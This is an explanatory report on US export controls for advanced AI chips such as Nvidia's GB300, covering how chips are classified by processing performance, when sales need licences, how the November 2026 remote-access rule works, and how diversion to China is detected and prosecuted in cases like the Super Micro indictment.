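# Export controls on AI chips such as Nvidia's GB300, and how diversion to barred buyers is detected and prosecuted

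## What is controlled, who enforces it and why

The United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips. A company sending one to China, or to a firm headquartered in China, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. They still apply after the goods leave the United States, so a Malaysian trader who resells a server lawfully exported to Malaysia from California can break US law without ever visiting the United States.

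Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from indictments, which set out what prosecutors intend to prove and carry less weight than a guilty plea or a verdict.

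### From a chip to a rack

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The main example is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made for computer graphics and suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the GPUs that this report is mainly about. Its B300 belongs to the Blackwell Ultra generation.

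A GB300 combines B300 GPUs with Grace, Nvidia's central processor (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system. Customers usually buy it as a liquid-cooled cabinet, the GB300 NVL72, which Nvidia says has 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* describes 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays that link every GPU to every other so that all 72 can work as one machine. A full cabinet needs up to 142 kilowatts.

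Sellers and reporters use the word "superchip" for two different things. In HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e*, a superchip is one Grace CPU with two GPUs, and a rack contains 36 of them. In OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's product text, it is two CPUs with four GPUs, and a rack contains 18. An invoice for 36 GB300 superchips could therefore be for one rack or two. Nvidia also uses the GB300 name for a superchip in a desktop workstation. B300 GPUs also come in more ordinary servers, and Nvidia's own model has eight, according to the reference page *NVIDIA DGX B300*.

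| Unit | B300 GPUs inside |
|---|---|
| B300 GPU | 1 |
| GB300 superchip (rack version) | 2 or 4, depending on who is counting |
| GB300 compute tray | 4 |
| DGX B300 server | 8 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 |

Regulators and prosecutors also use different measures. BIS controls both the chip and the computer that contains it, under separate classification codes (3A090 and 4A090), and grades chips by a measure of speed called total processing performance. Under its newest rule, BIS adds up this measure across the whole site for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Prosecutors tend to count servers and dollars. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports the allegation that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. Dollar totals like this are hard to compare with estimates in chips, because nobody can convert them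 into a number of GPUs without knowing which models the servers held and what the buyer paid.

### The companies and the agencies

Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used. Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry fabricates it on a silicon wafer, and a packager mounts it with its memory. A server maker such as Super Micro then builds it into a computer, which a distributor may buy and resell. Finally, a data centre operator runs the computer, either for its own work or for customers who rent computing time over a network. The designer may therefore be two or three sales away from the final user, and each seller deals directly only with the next buyer.

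The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises BIS to write the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out what needs a licence, and to rule on applications. BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments approves each addition to the list.

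BIS also enforces its own rules. Its officials may investigate abroad, check a buyer before granting a licence, and visit afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be. Those visits depend heavily on the host country's cooperation. When BIS announced the first chip controls, it also adopted a policy for governments that obstruct its checks. If a government's inaction delays a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company being checked on a public list of unverified parties, and after another 60 days it can start moving the company to the Entity List. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases in federal court.

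The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the latest rule in November 2026 and remains the agency to which exporters apply, but it did not write the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the think tank CFR who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

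### One shipment, leg by leg

Suppose a server maker in San Jose, California, sells 50 servers with eight B300 GPUs each to a data centre company in Johor, Malaysia, and the paperwork names Johor as the place of use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines the legal terms that apply to this sale.

Sending the servers out of California is an export. Before shipping, the maker has to work out whether it needs a licence, which is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular buyer for a particular use. Since 19 November 2026, shipments to Malaysia have needed a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files the required reports. Before that date, BIS did not enforce a licence requirement just because the destination was Malaysia.

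If the Johor company sells the servers to a neighbouring firm whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, China, the sale is an in-country transfer, even if the machines stay in the same building. The EAR define such a transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. This one needs a licence because the parent is headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one under a US arms embargo. A parent headquartered in Macau would trigger the same requirement. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) put the group at more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea. China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, matters most for AI chips.

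If the new owner then flies the servers to Shenzhen, that is a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another), and it needs a licence because of the destination.

The San Jose maker cannot escape the China rules by routing goods through a third country, because the EAR treat a shipment that merely passes through Malaysia on its way to China as an export to China. Diversion means sending goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or licensed, as when servers declared for Johor end up in Shenzhen. Whether the maker is also guilty depends largely on what it knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that diversion was highly probable, which investigators can infer from ignored warning signs. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege a similar route with an extra stop. According to CFO Dive, the indictment describes servers that went from the United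 States to Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia, and on to China in unmarked boxes.

American law can govern a sale between two firms in Johor because the EAR apply to US-origin goods wherever they are, and to certain foreign-made goods produced directly with American technology or software. Without that second category, a chip from a foundry outside the United States could fall beyond BIS's reach. The seller of an item covered by the EAR has to check whether the sale needs a licence, since not every sale does.

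In another variation, the servers stay in Johor and the Shenzhen company rents them over the internet, so only data crosses a border. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described this as a loophole through which Chinese companies could use advanced chips they could not buy. The November 2026 rule narrows the loophole by requiring a licence for chips that will supply such customers with large amounts of computing power.

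### The case for the controls, and the objection that changed them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It justified them by stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), make faster and more accurate military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, added that China was using its supercomputing to "monitor, track, and surveil" its own citizens.

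Four years later, the government's argument focuses on AI models themselves. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, warns that enough computing power lets a company train and run models that could support military and intelligence work. Its examples include better weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older documents use "AI", because Executive Order 14434 changed the official term.) This reasoning explains why renting computing power came under control, since if the danger lies in the trained model, it matters little whether the chips that trained it were in Shenzhen or Johor.

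The objection that has changed the rules most is that they were too broad. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted the world's countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Industry and US allies and partners protested, and the Trump administration then adopted their objection. The Commerce Department argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status".

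The department still meant to restrict sales to China. In the same announcement it promised to keep the technology from adversaries, and it issued guidance on diversion and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. The two administrations disagreed about how much of the burden should fall on buyers in third countries, which depends on how much diversion passes through those countries. If there is little, a worldwide licence burdens thousands of honest buyers to catch a few, but if there is a lot, a control that stops at China's border is easy to evade. The November 2026 rule drops the worldwide system and singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers there now carry part of the burden that the department had condemned eighteen months earlier, though far fewer countries are affected.

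### The rules by date

Courts judge a shipment by the rules in force when it took place, so the same sale can be lawful in one year and a crime in another.

- October 2022: BIS released the first controls on 7 October. They covered certain advanced chips and the computers that contain them, along with equipment for making semiconductors. The chip controls took effect on 21 October.
- October 2023: BIS revised those controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which brought in more products and more countries. It also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
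- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides the worldwide chip licence it contained the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.
- May 2025: On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed on the books, and in April 2026 the published EAR still contained its provision on model weights. Anyone reading the regulations in that period could find requirements that the government had disowned.
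- January 2026: BIS loosened its policy towards China itself. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips to China and Macau with a case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply.
- November 2026: The current rule took effect on 19 November. It extended the controls to remote access, added the five diversion-risk countries and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. As an "interim final" rule it applied at once, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, after which BIS may revise it again.

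## Deciding whether a chip is controlled

The server maker in San Jose must classify its servers before it can tell whether its sale to Johor needs a licence. To do this, it finds their Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that lists controlled goods. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. Exporters usually classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. Classifying a data centre chip is mostly arithmetic on figures from its maker's data sheet.

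### Speed and density

The EAR rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models mostly use this kind of arithmetic. Chipmakers count each step as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in each number. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or with 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

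Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length largely cancels that difference. If two number formats still give different totals, the higher total counts. Many data sheets also list a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros, but the EAR use the "dense" speed, which doesn't assume any skipping.

The other measure is performance density:

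Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is measured in square millimetres and includes every logic die (a single piece of processor silicon) with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that most chipmakers adopted around the 16-nanometre generation. A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
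|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both entries if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, does not qualify because its TPP is about 5,285.

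The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these limits in October 2023. Its original 2022 test covered only fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed but had slower links. BIS then decided that such chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025) and dropped link speed from the test. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from getting around the main limit by combining many small, efficient chips that each fall below it. The summary BIS published with the November 2026 rule lists no change to the thresholds.

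### The sum for the GB300 and three older chips

Nvidia's published specifications list each GPU in a GB300 rack at 15,000 teraflops of dense performance in FP4 (a 4-bit format), 5,000 at 8 bits and 2,500 at 16 bits.

| GPU | Format | Dense teraflops | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (in GB300) | FP4 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| B300 (in GB300) | FP8 | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |
| B300 (in GB300) | FP16 | 2,500 | 16 | 40,000 |
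| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| H200 | FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| H20 | FP8 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |

FP4 gives the highest total, so the GPU's TPP is 60,000, or 12.5 times the limit in 3A090.a. That is enough to classify it without knowing its die area. The choice of format doesn't change the classification, but it does affect the total for a whole site. The new data centre threshold of 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 200 of these GPUs at the FP4 figure and 300 at the FP8 figure.

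The H100 and H200 have the same processor speed but different memory. Both are well above the 3A090.a threshold. The H200 is still slow enough for the case-by-case licence review that BIS introduced in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and its reported specifications fall just below the table's thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, and the third row starts at 2,400. The fourth row starts at a TPP of 1,600, so the H20 stays out of that row only because of its density. On the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, the H20's density is about 2.9, below the row's minimum of 3.2. If the test had not included density, Nvidia could have lost much less speed by shrinking the die.

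A chip that falls below every threshold can still need a licence, because BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the government had done this for the H20. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, and the H20 could move data to and from its memory faster than the H100. The speed of that transfer often limits how fast a model can answer questions. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be very useful to a company that mainly wants to run models.

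### Servers, racks and memory

The San Jose company sells servers, which come under 4A090. That entry covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip above the 3A090 limits. One such chip is enough, so a GB300 NVL72 rack is covered without adding up its 72 GPUs, and so is a single compute tray or a GB300 desktop workstation. In 2024 BIS applied the same logic to notifications. Its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* explains that an exporter that has to notify the bureau before shipping a certain chip also has to do so before shipping a computer that contains it.

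Many servers and some chips also perform encryption, which has separate entries on the control list, such as 5A002 and 5A992. An exporter could once have classified an AI server under one of those entries and not applied the chip controls. BIS closed that gap by adding ".z" paragraphs to other entries for products that also meet the limits of 3A090 or 4A090. An invoice for AI servers may therefore show 5A992.z, which an auditor who searches shipping records only for 4A090 would miss.

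High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. A designer who cannot buy Nvidia's GPUs still needs HBM to build a competitive alternative. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore added HBM to the controls, as 3A090.c. A stack is controlled if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves 819 gigabytes per second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives about 7.4.

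That entry covers memory sold separately. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, and the package's main function is processing, the exporter classifies the whole package by its TPP. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control on data centres that serve Chinese customers does not cover 3A090.c.

### Why a chip from Taiwan falls under US law

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan, and a server with those GPUs can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. The EAR still cover it through the foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip or computer that meets the limits described above is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. Chips from a foundry that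 etches wafers with American machines meet the plant condition even if the designer, the foundry and the buyer are all foreign.

The rule covers only chips made with US technology, software or tools. BIS considered it "extremely challenging" to exceed the thresholds without them, so it expects the rule to cover nearly every chip above the thresholds. The rule first applied to shipments to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to all destinations. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026, when it removed most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

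A foreign-made product can also fall under the EAR if it contains enough controlled US-origin content. The de minimis rule sets the limit at 25 per cent of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and at 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A $100,000 machine built in Taiwan with $20,000 of controlled American parts is therefore under the limit for China.

A low share of American content does not exempt a product that the foreign direct product rule already covers, though sellers sometimes assume it does. The November 2026 rule also bars sellers from relying on de minimis if they know that covered US-origin chips are going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. This applies even if the chips have been built into a foreign machine.

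### The presumption against foundry customers

Whoever does this calculation must know how fast the chip is, and a foundry often does not. BIS found several reasons why a foundry might be unable to check what a customer tells it. Contracts can prohibit the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway. If another company packages the chip, the foundry may never see the finished product.

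BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into a much more powerful product.

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to start from the opposite assumption. If they export a logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or a later one, or any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the EAR presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Phone processors and network chips are made this way as well, so BIS provided three ways to rebut the presumption:

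- The designer is one that BIS trusts. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others can count as "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and supply information that the foundry passes to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
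- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Approval of the designer removes only the presumption that a chip is controlled. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its B300 still falls under 3A090.a because its calculated performance meets the threshold.

Foundries and packagers calculate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into each square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 20 billion, even if the designer put fewer on it. Two such dies in one package count as 40 billion, which is over the limit. The method is crude, but a foundry or packager can measure its inputs without trusting the customer.

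The authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for full approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

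Under the November 2026 rule, designers can no longer use the two routes that depend on counting transistors if they or their ultimate parent are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in one of the five diversion-risk countries (이형두, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The trusted-designer route is the only one left to them. A Singaporean company can still apply to become an approved designer unless it has a Chinese parent, in which case its foundry needs a licence.

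이형두 describes the target as Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to keep each part below the transistor limit. Genuine small designers in those countries have lost the same routes, and 이형두 expects the Korean foundries and packagers that serve them to bear some of the cost. A start-up in Bangkok with a five-billion-transistor network chip now has to win approval, or its foundry has to get a licence, even though the chip is clearly not a GPU.

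The effect on Chinese designers was quick. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two unnamed people as saying that TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence. Those customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules. Another unnamed source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, though Reuters could not verify under what arrangements. If that is right, the transistor routes had left Chinese designers considerable access to advanced manufacturing, since most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or less.

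### Wrong classifications and how they surface

An exporter can miscalculate a chip's TPP by honest mistake, for example by using the sparse speed. For the H200, that would double the TPP to 31,664 and make the chip look too fast for case-by-case review. An exporter who considers only one number format can also rate a chip too low. Neither mistake could take a GB300 out of 3A090.a, because even its lower totals are more than eight times the limit, so a seller who ships one as an uncontrolled computer would struggle to explain it as a miscalculation.

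Misclassification is a more serious problem at the foundry, where the customer may be the only party who knows the chip's real figures. In the best-known suspected case, Reuters reported in October 2024 that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and found a TSMC-made die inside. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip reportedly matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, an administrative decision that requires no court finding.

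A teardown works only after the chips have left the factory. To catch problems earlier, BIS gave foundries a vetting form for authorised designers. The form includes questions about whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it must treat the answer as a warning sign and investigate before going ahead. Under TSMC's new guidance, according to The Straits Times, staff also check a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging provider and shipping routes, including when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

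## Deciding whether a sale needs a licence

A GB300 rack has the same classification whoever buys it. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Where is the rack going?
2. Where do the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters?
3. Is anyone involved in the sale on a restricted list?
4. What will the buyer use it for?

The answer to any one of these questions can trigger a licence requirement. A sale to a buyer in an unrestricted country may still need a licence because of the buyer's parent company. If a listed company is receiving the goods, the sale needs a licence whoever the parent is.

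The first question is where the chips are going. Chips above the 3A090.a thresholds, and computers containing them, need a licence to go to countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), with a few exceptions for allies. China is in all three groups. D:4 has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which is why Gulf data centres needed US licences well before the newest rule. Germany and Japan are in none of the groups, so a sale there needs a licence only if the answer to one of the other questions requires it.

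The last question depends on what the seller knows. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods will help someone build weapons of mass destruction or are for certain military users. The November 2026 control on remote access works the same way.

### Why a Thai subsidiary counts as a Chinese buyer

The headquarters question concerns the ultimate parent of the company named on the invoice, meaning the company at the top of its ownership chain. A Thai company with Thai staff and a Bangkok address therefore counts as a Chinese buyer for this purpose if a Shenzhen company owns it through a Singapore holding company.

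BIS added this test in October 2023 because a control based on destination alone would have let Chinese companies buy the same chips for their foreign offices. Those offices could then have trained models for the parent or sent the hardware on.

The headquarters test became harder to apply confidently after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it was unclear which parts of that rule remained valid. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Trump administration officials examined whether companies had used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and that a May 2026 memorandum reaffirmed the government's position that such sales are restricted. Because the memorandum reaffirmed an existing requirement, a seller cannot assume that earlier shipments to such subsidiaries were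 lawful. In November, BIS again described the test as an existing control.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on social media that the Chinese AI company Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". He alleged a breach of export rules, which is not a criminal charge or a court finding. Whether the rules were broken depends on what Moonshot did. If it or a subsidiary took possession of servers without a licence, the headquarters test would apply. If it only rented computing time on someone else's servers, the position was different, because US export controls did not then bar data centres from offering remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

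The test is limited to the ultimate parent, and a Chinese investor with a 30 per cent stake is usually not a parent. Under the November rule, data centres, foundries and chip exporters should check their customers for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but a minority stake does not automatically make the customer a Chinese company.

### Listed companies and the firms they own

The Entity List applies wherever the listed company is located. A sale needs a licence if a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient such as a freight forwarder, the final recipient or the end user. An exporter therefore has to check every party to the transaction, because checking only the paying customer would miss a listed forwarder in Hong Kong, for example.

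For years a listing covered the named company but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS treated common ownership as a warning sign, which the exporter had to assess. A listed company could exploit this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to stop that. It extended a listed company's licence requirement to any firm in which listed companies together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. A distributor owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would fall under the rule, even though neither has a majority.

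The rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the 50 per cent test applies again unless the government has extended the pause. An exporter needs to confirm that it has been extended before relying on the older, narrower test.

For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers most of the cases that the affiliates rule covers, because a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company has a Chinese parent. The affiliates rule matters more when several listed companies hold minority stakes, or when the listed owner is based outside the arms-embargoed countries. It can also make a licence harder to get.

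### From a worldwide licence to five countries

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the destination would have affected how easily a buyer could get the chips more than whether the seller needed a licence. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, had broad exceptions. Arms-embargoed countries faced refusal. Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, each had a default quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or 13,000 of the GPUs used in GB300 racks. Large cloud companies could apply for a special status that let them build outside the quotas.

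The rule also had an exception for small orders. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for six GB300 racks.

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule that removed this system also dropped several licence exceptions but kept one for certain manufacturing work. The rule restored the earlier requirements for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

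The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the export control system. Countries outside the five therefore have a reason to police their own resellers before the United States adds them.

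In the five countries, the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers depends on who the final recipient or end user is. A distributor that plans to resell the racks is neither, so its American ownership would not be enough if the racks were going to a Thai customer.

Whoever makes the export, reexport or in-country transfer must meet the reporting requirements. The exclusion applies only if they do, so a seller who skips the report may have shipped without a required licence, even if the buyer is who it claims to be. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

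### How BIS reviews an application

The applicant tells BIS what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS generally refers the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case can go to an interagency committee and, eventually, to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but time officials spend waiting for information may not count towards that limit.

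The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case is an exception, whereas under case-by-case review, officials weigh the risks without assuming an answer. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for sales to China covers the H200 but not the GB300, whose GPUs have almost three times the permitted total processing performance (TPP) and exceed the memory bandwidth limit, at about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

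Approval for an H200 sale comes with conditions. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) lists five:

- A third party must carry out a technical review of the shipment.
- Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers.
- Nvidia must certify that there is enough supply for the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must attest that it will not use the chips for military purposes.
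- The US government receives a 25 per cent fee.

The attestation is the only condition on this list that concerns what happens to the chips after delivery, and it comes from the buyer. The other conditions protect American customers, raise money or confirm what is being shipped. They cannot show officials whether a commercial data centre is also doing work for the Chinese military.

The conditions were barely tested for months because few chips arrived. By May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a chip (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite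 approvals*, 2026).

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, also needed Chinese import licences. According to James, US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

By November the number of approved companies had risen to about two dozen, including Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, attributes that figure to unnamed people familiar with the approvals. It also mentions a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. Under US rules those chips had already reached China, whether or not Beijing let them into the mainland.

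### The approved company with an empty office

The New York Times investigated whom BIS had approved. In *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their report, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) describe a visit to the registered address of New Matrix, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. They found an unfinished grey shell with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company.

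New Matrix was 17 months old, and BIS had cleared it to build H200 chips into AI servers. That makes it an assembler, though Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes it as an approved buyer. The distinction is useful because an assembler passes its servers on to other companies, so BIS needs to know who the assembler's customers are as well as who the assembler is.

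Chinese corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper they thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond. The newspaper had reported in September on another approved company, Maginfra, whose office also appeared unused. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

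Before approving an assembler, an official would want an explanation for the empty registered office and the overlapping names in corporate records, both of which were easy to find. The empty office does not prove that anyone diverted a chip, since a young company may do its work somewhere else, and the overlapping names do not establish the 50 per cent ownership that the affiliates rule requires.

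BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It also cited $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026, but neither figure shows how New Matrix passed the review. Nvidia replied that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the newspaper she doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure companies followed the licence terms.

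Rushed reviews may have been part of the problem. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Their account does not show that he intervened in the New Matrix case.

### Three GB300 orders

Suppose the San Jose server maker receives three orders on 1 December 2026, each for one GB300 NVL72 rack. None of the companies involved is on a restricted list.

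| | US cloud firm in Malaysia | Singapore start-up | Chinese firm's Thai subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | One of the five countries | One of the five countries | One of the five countries |
| Ultimate headquarters | United States | Singapore | China |
| Planned use | General cloud services | Training a medical imaging model | Training a language model |
| Licence before 19 November | Not enforced | Not enforced | Required |
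| Licence on 1 December | Not required if the seller reports | Required | Required, and refusal is likely |

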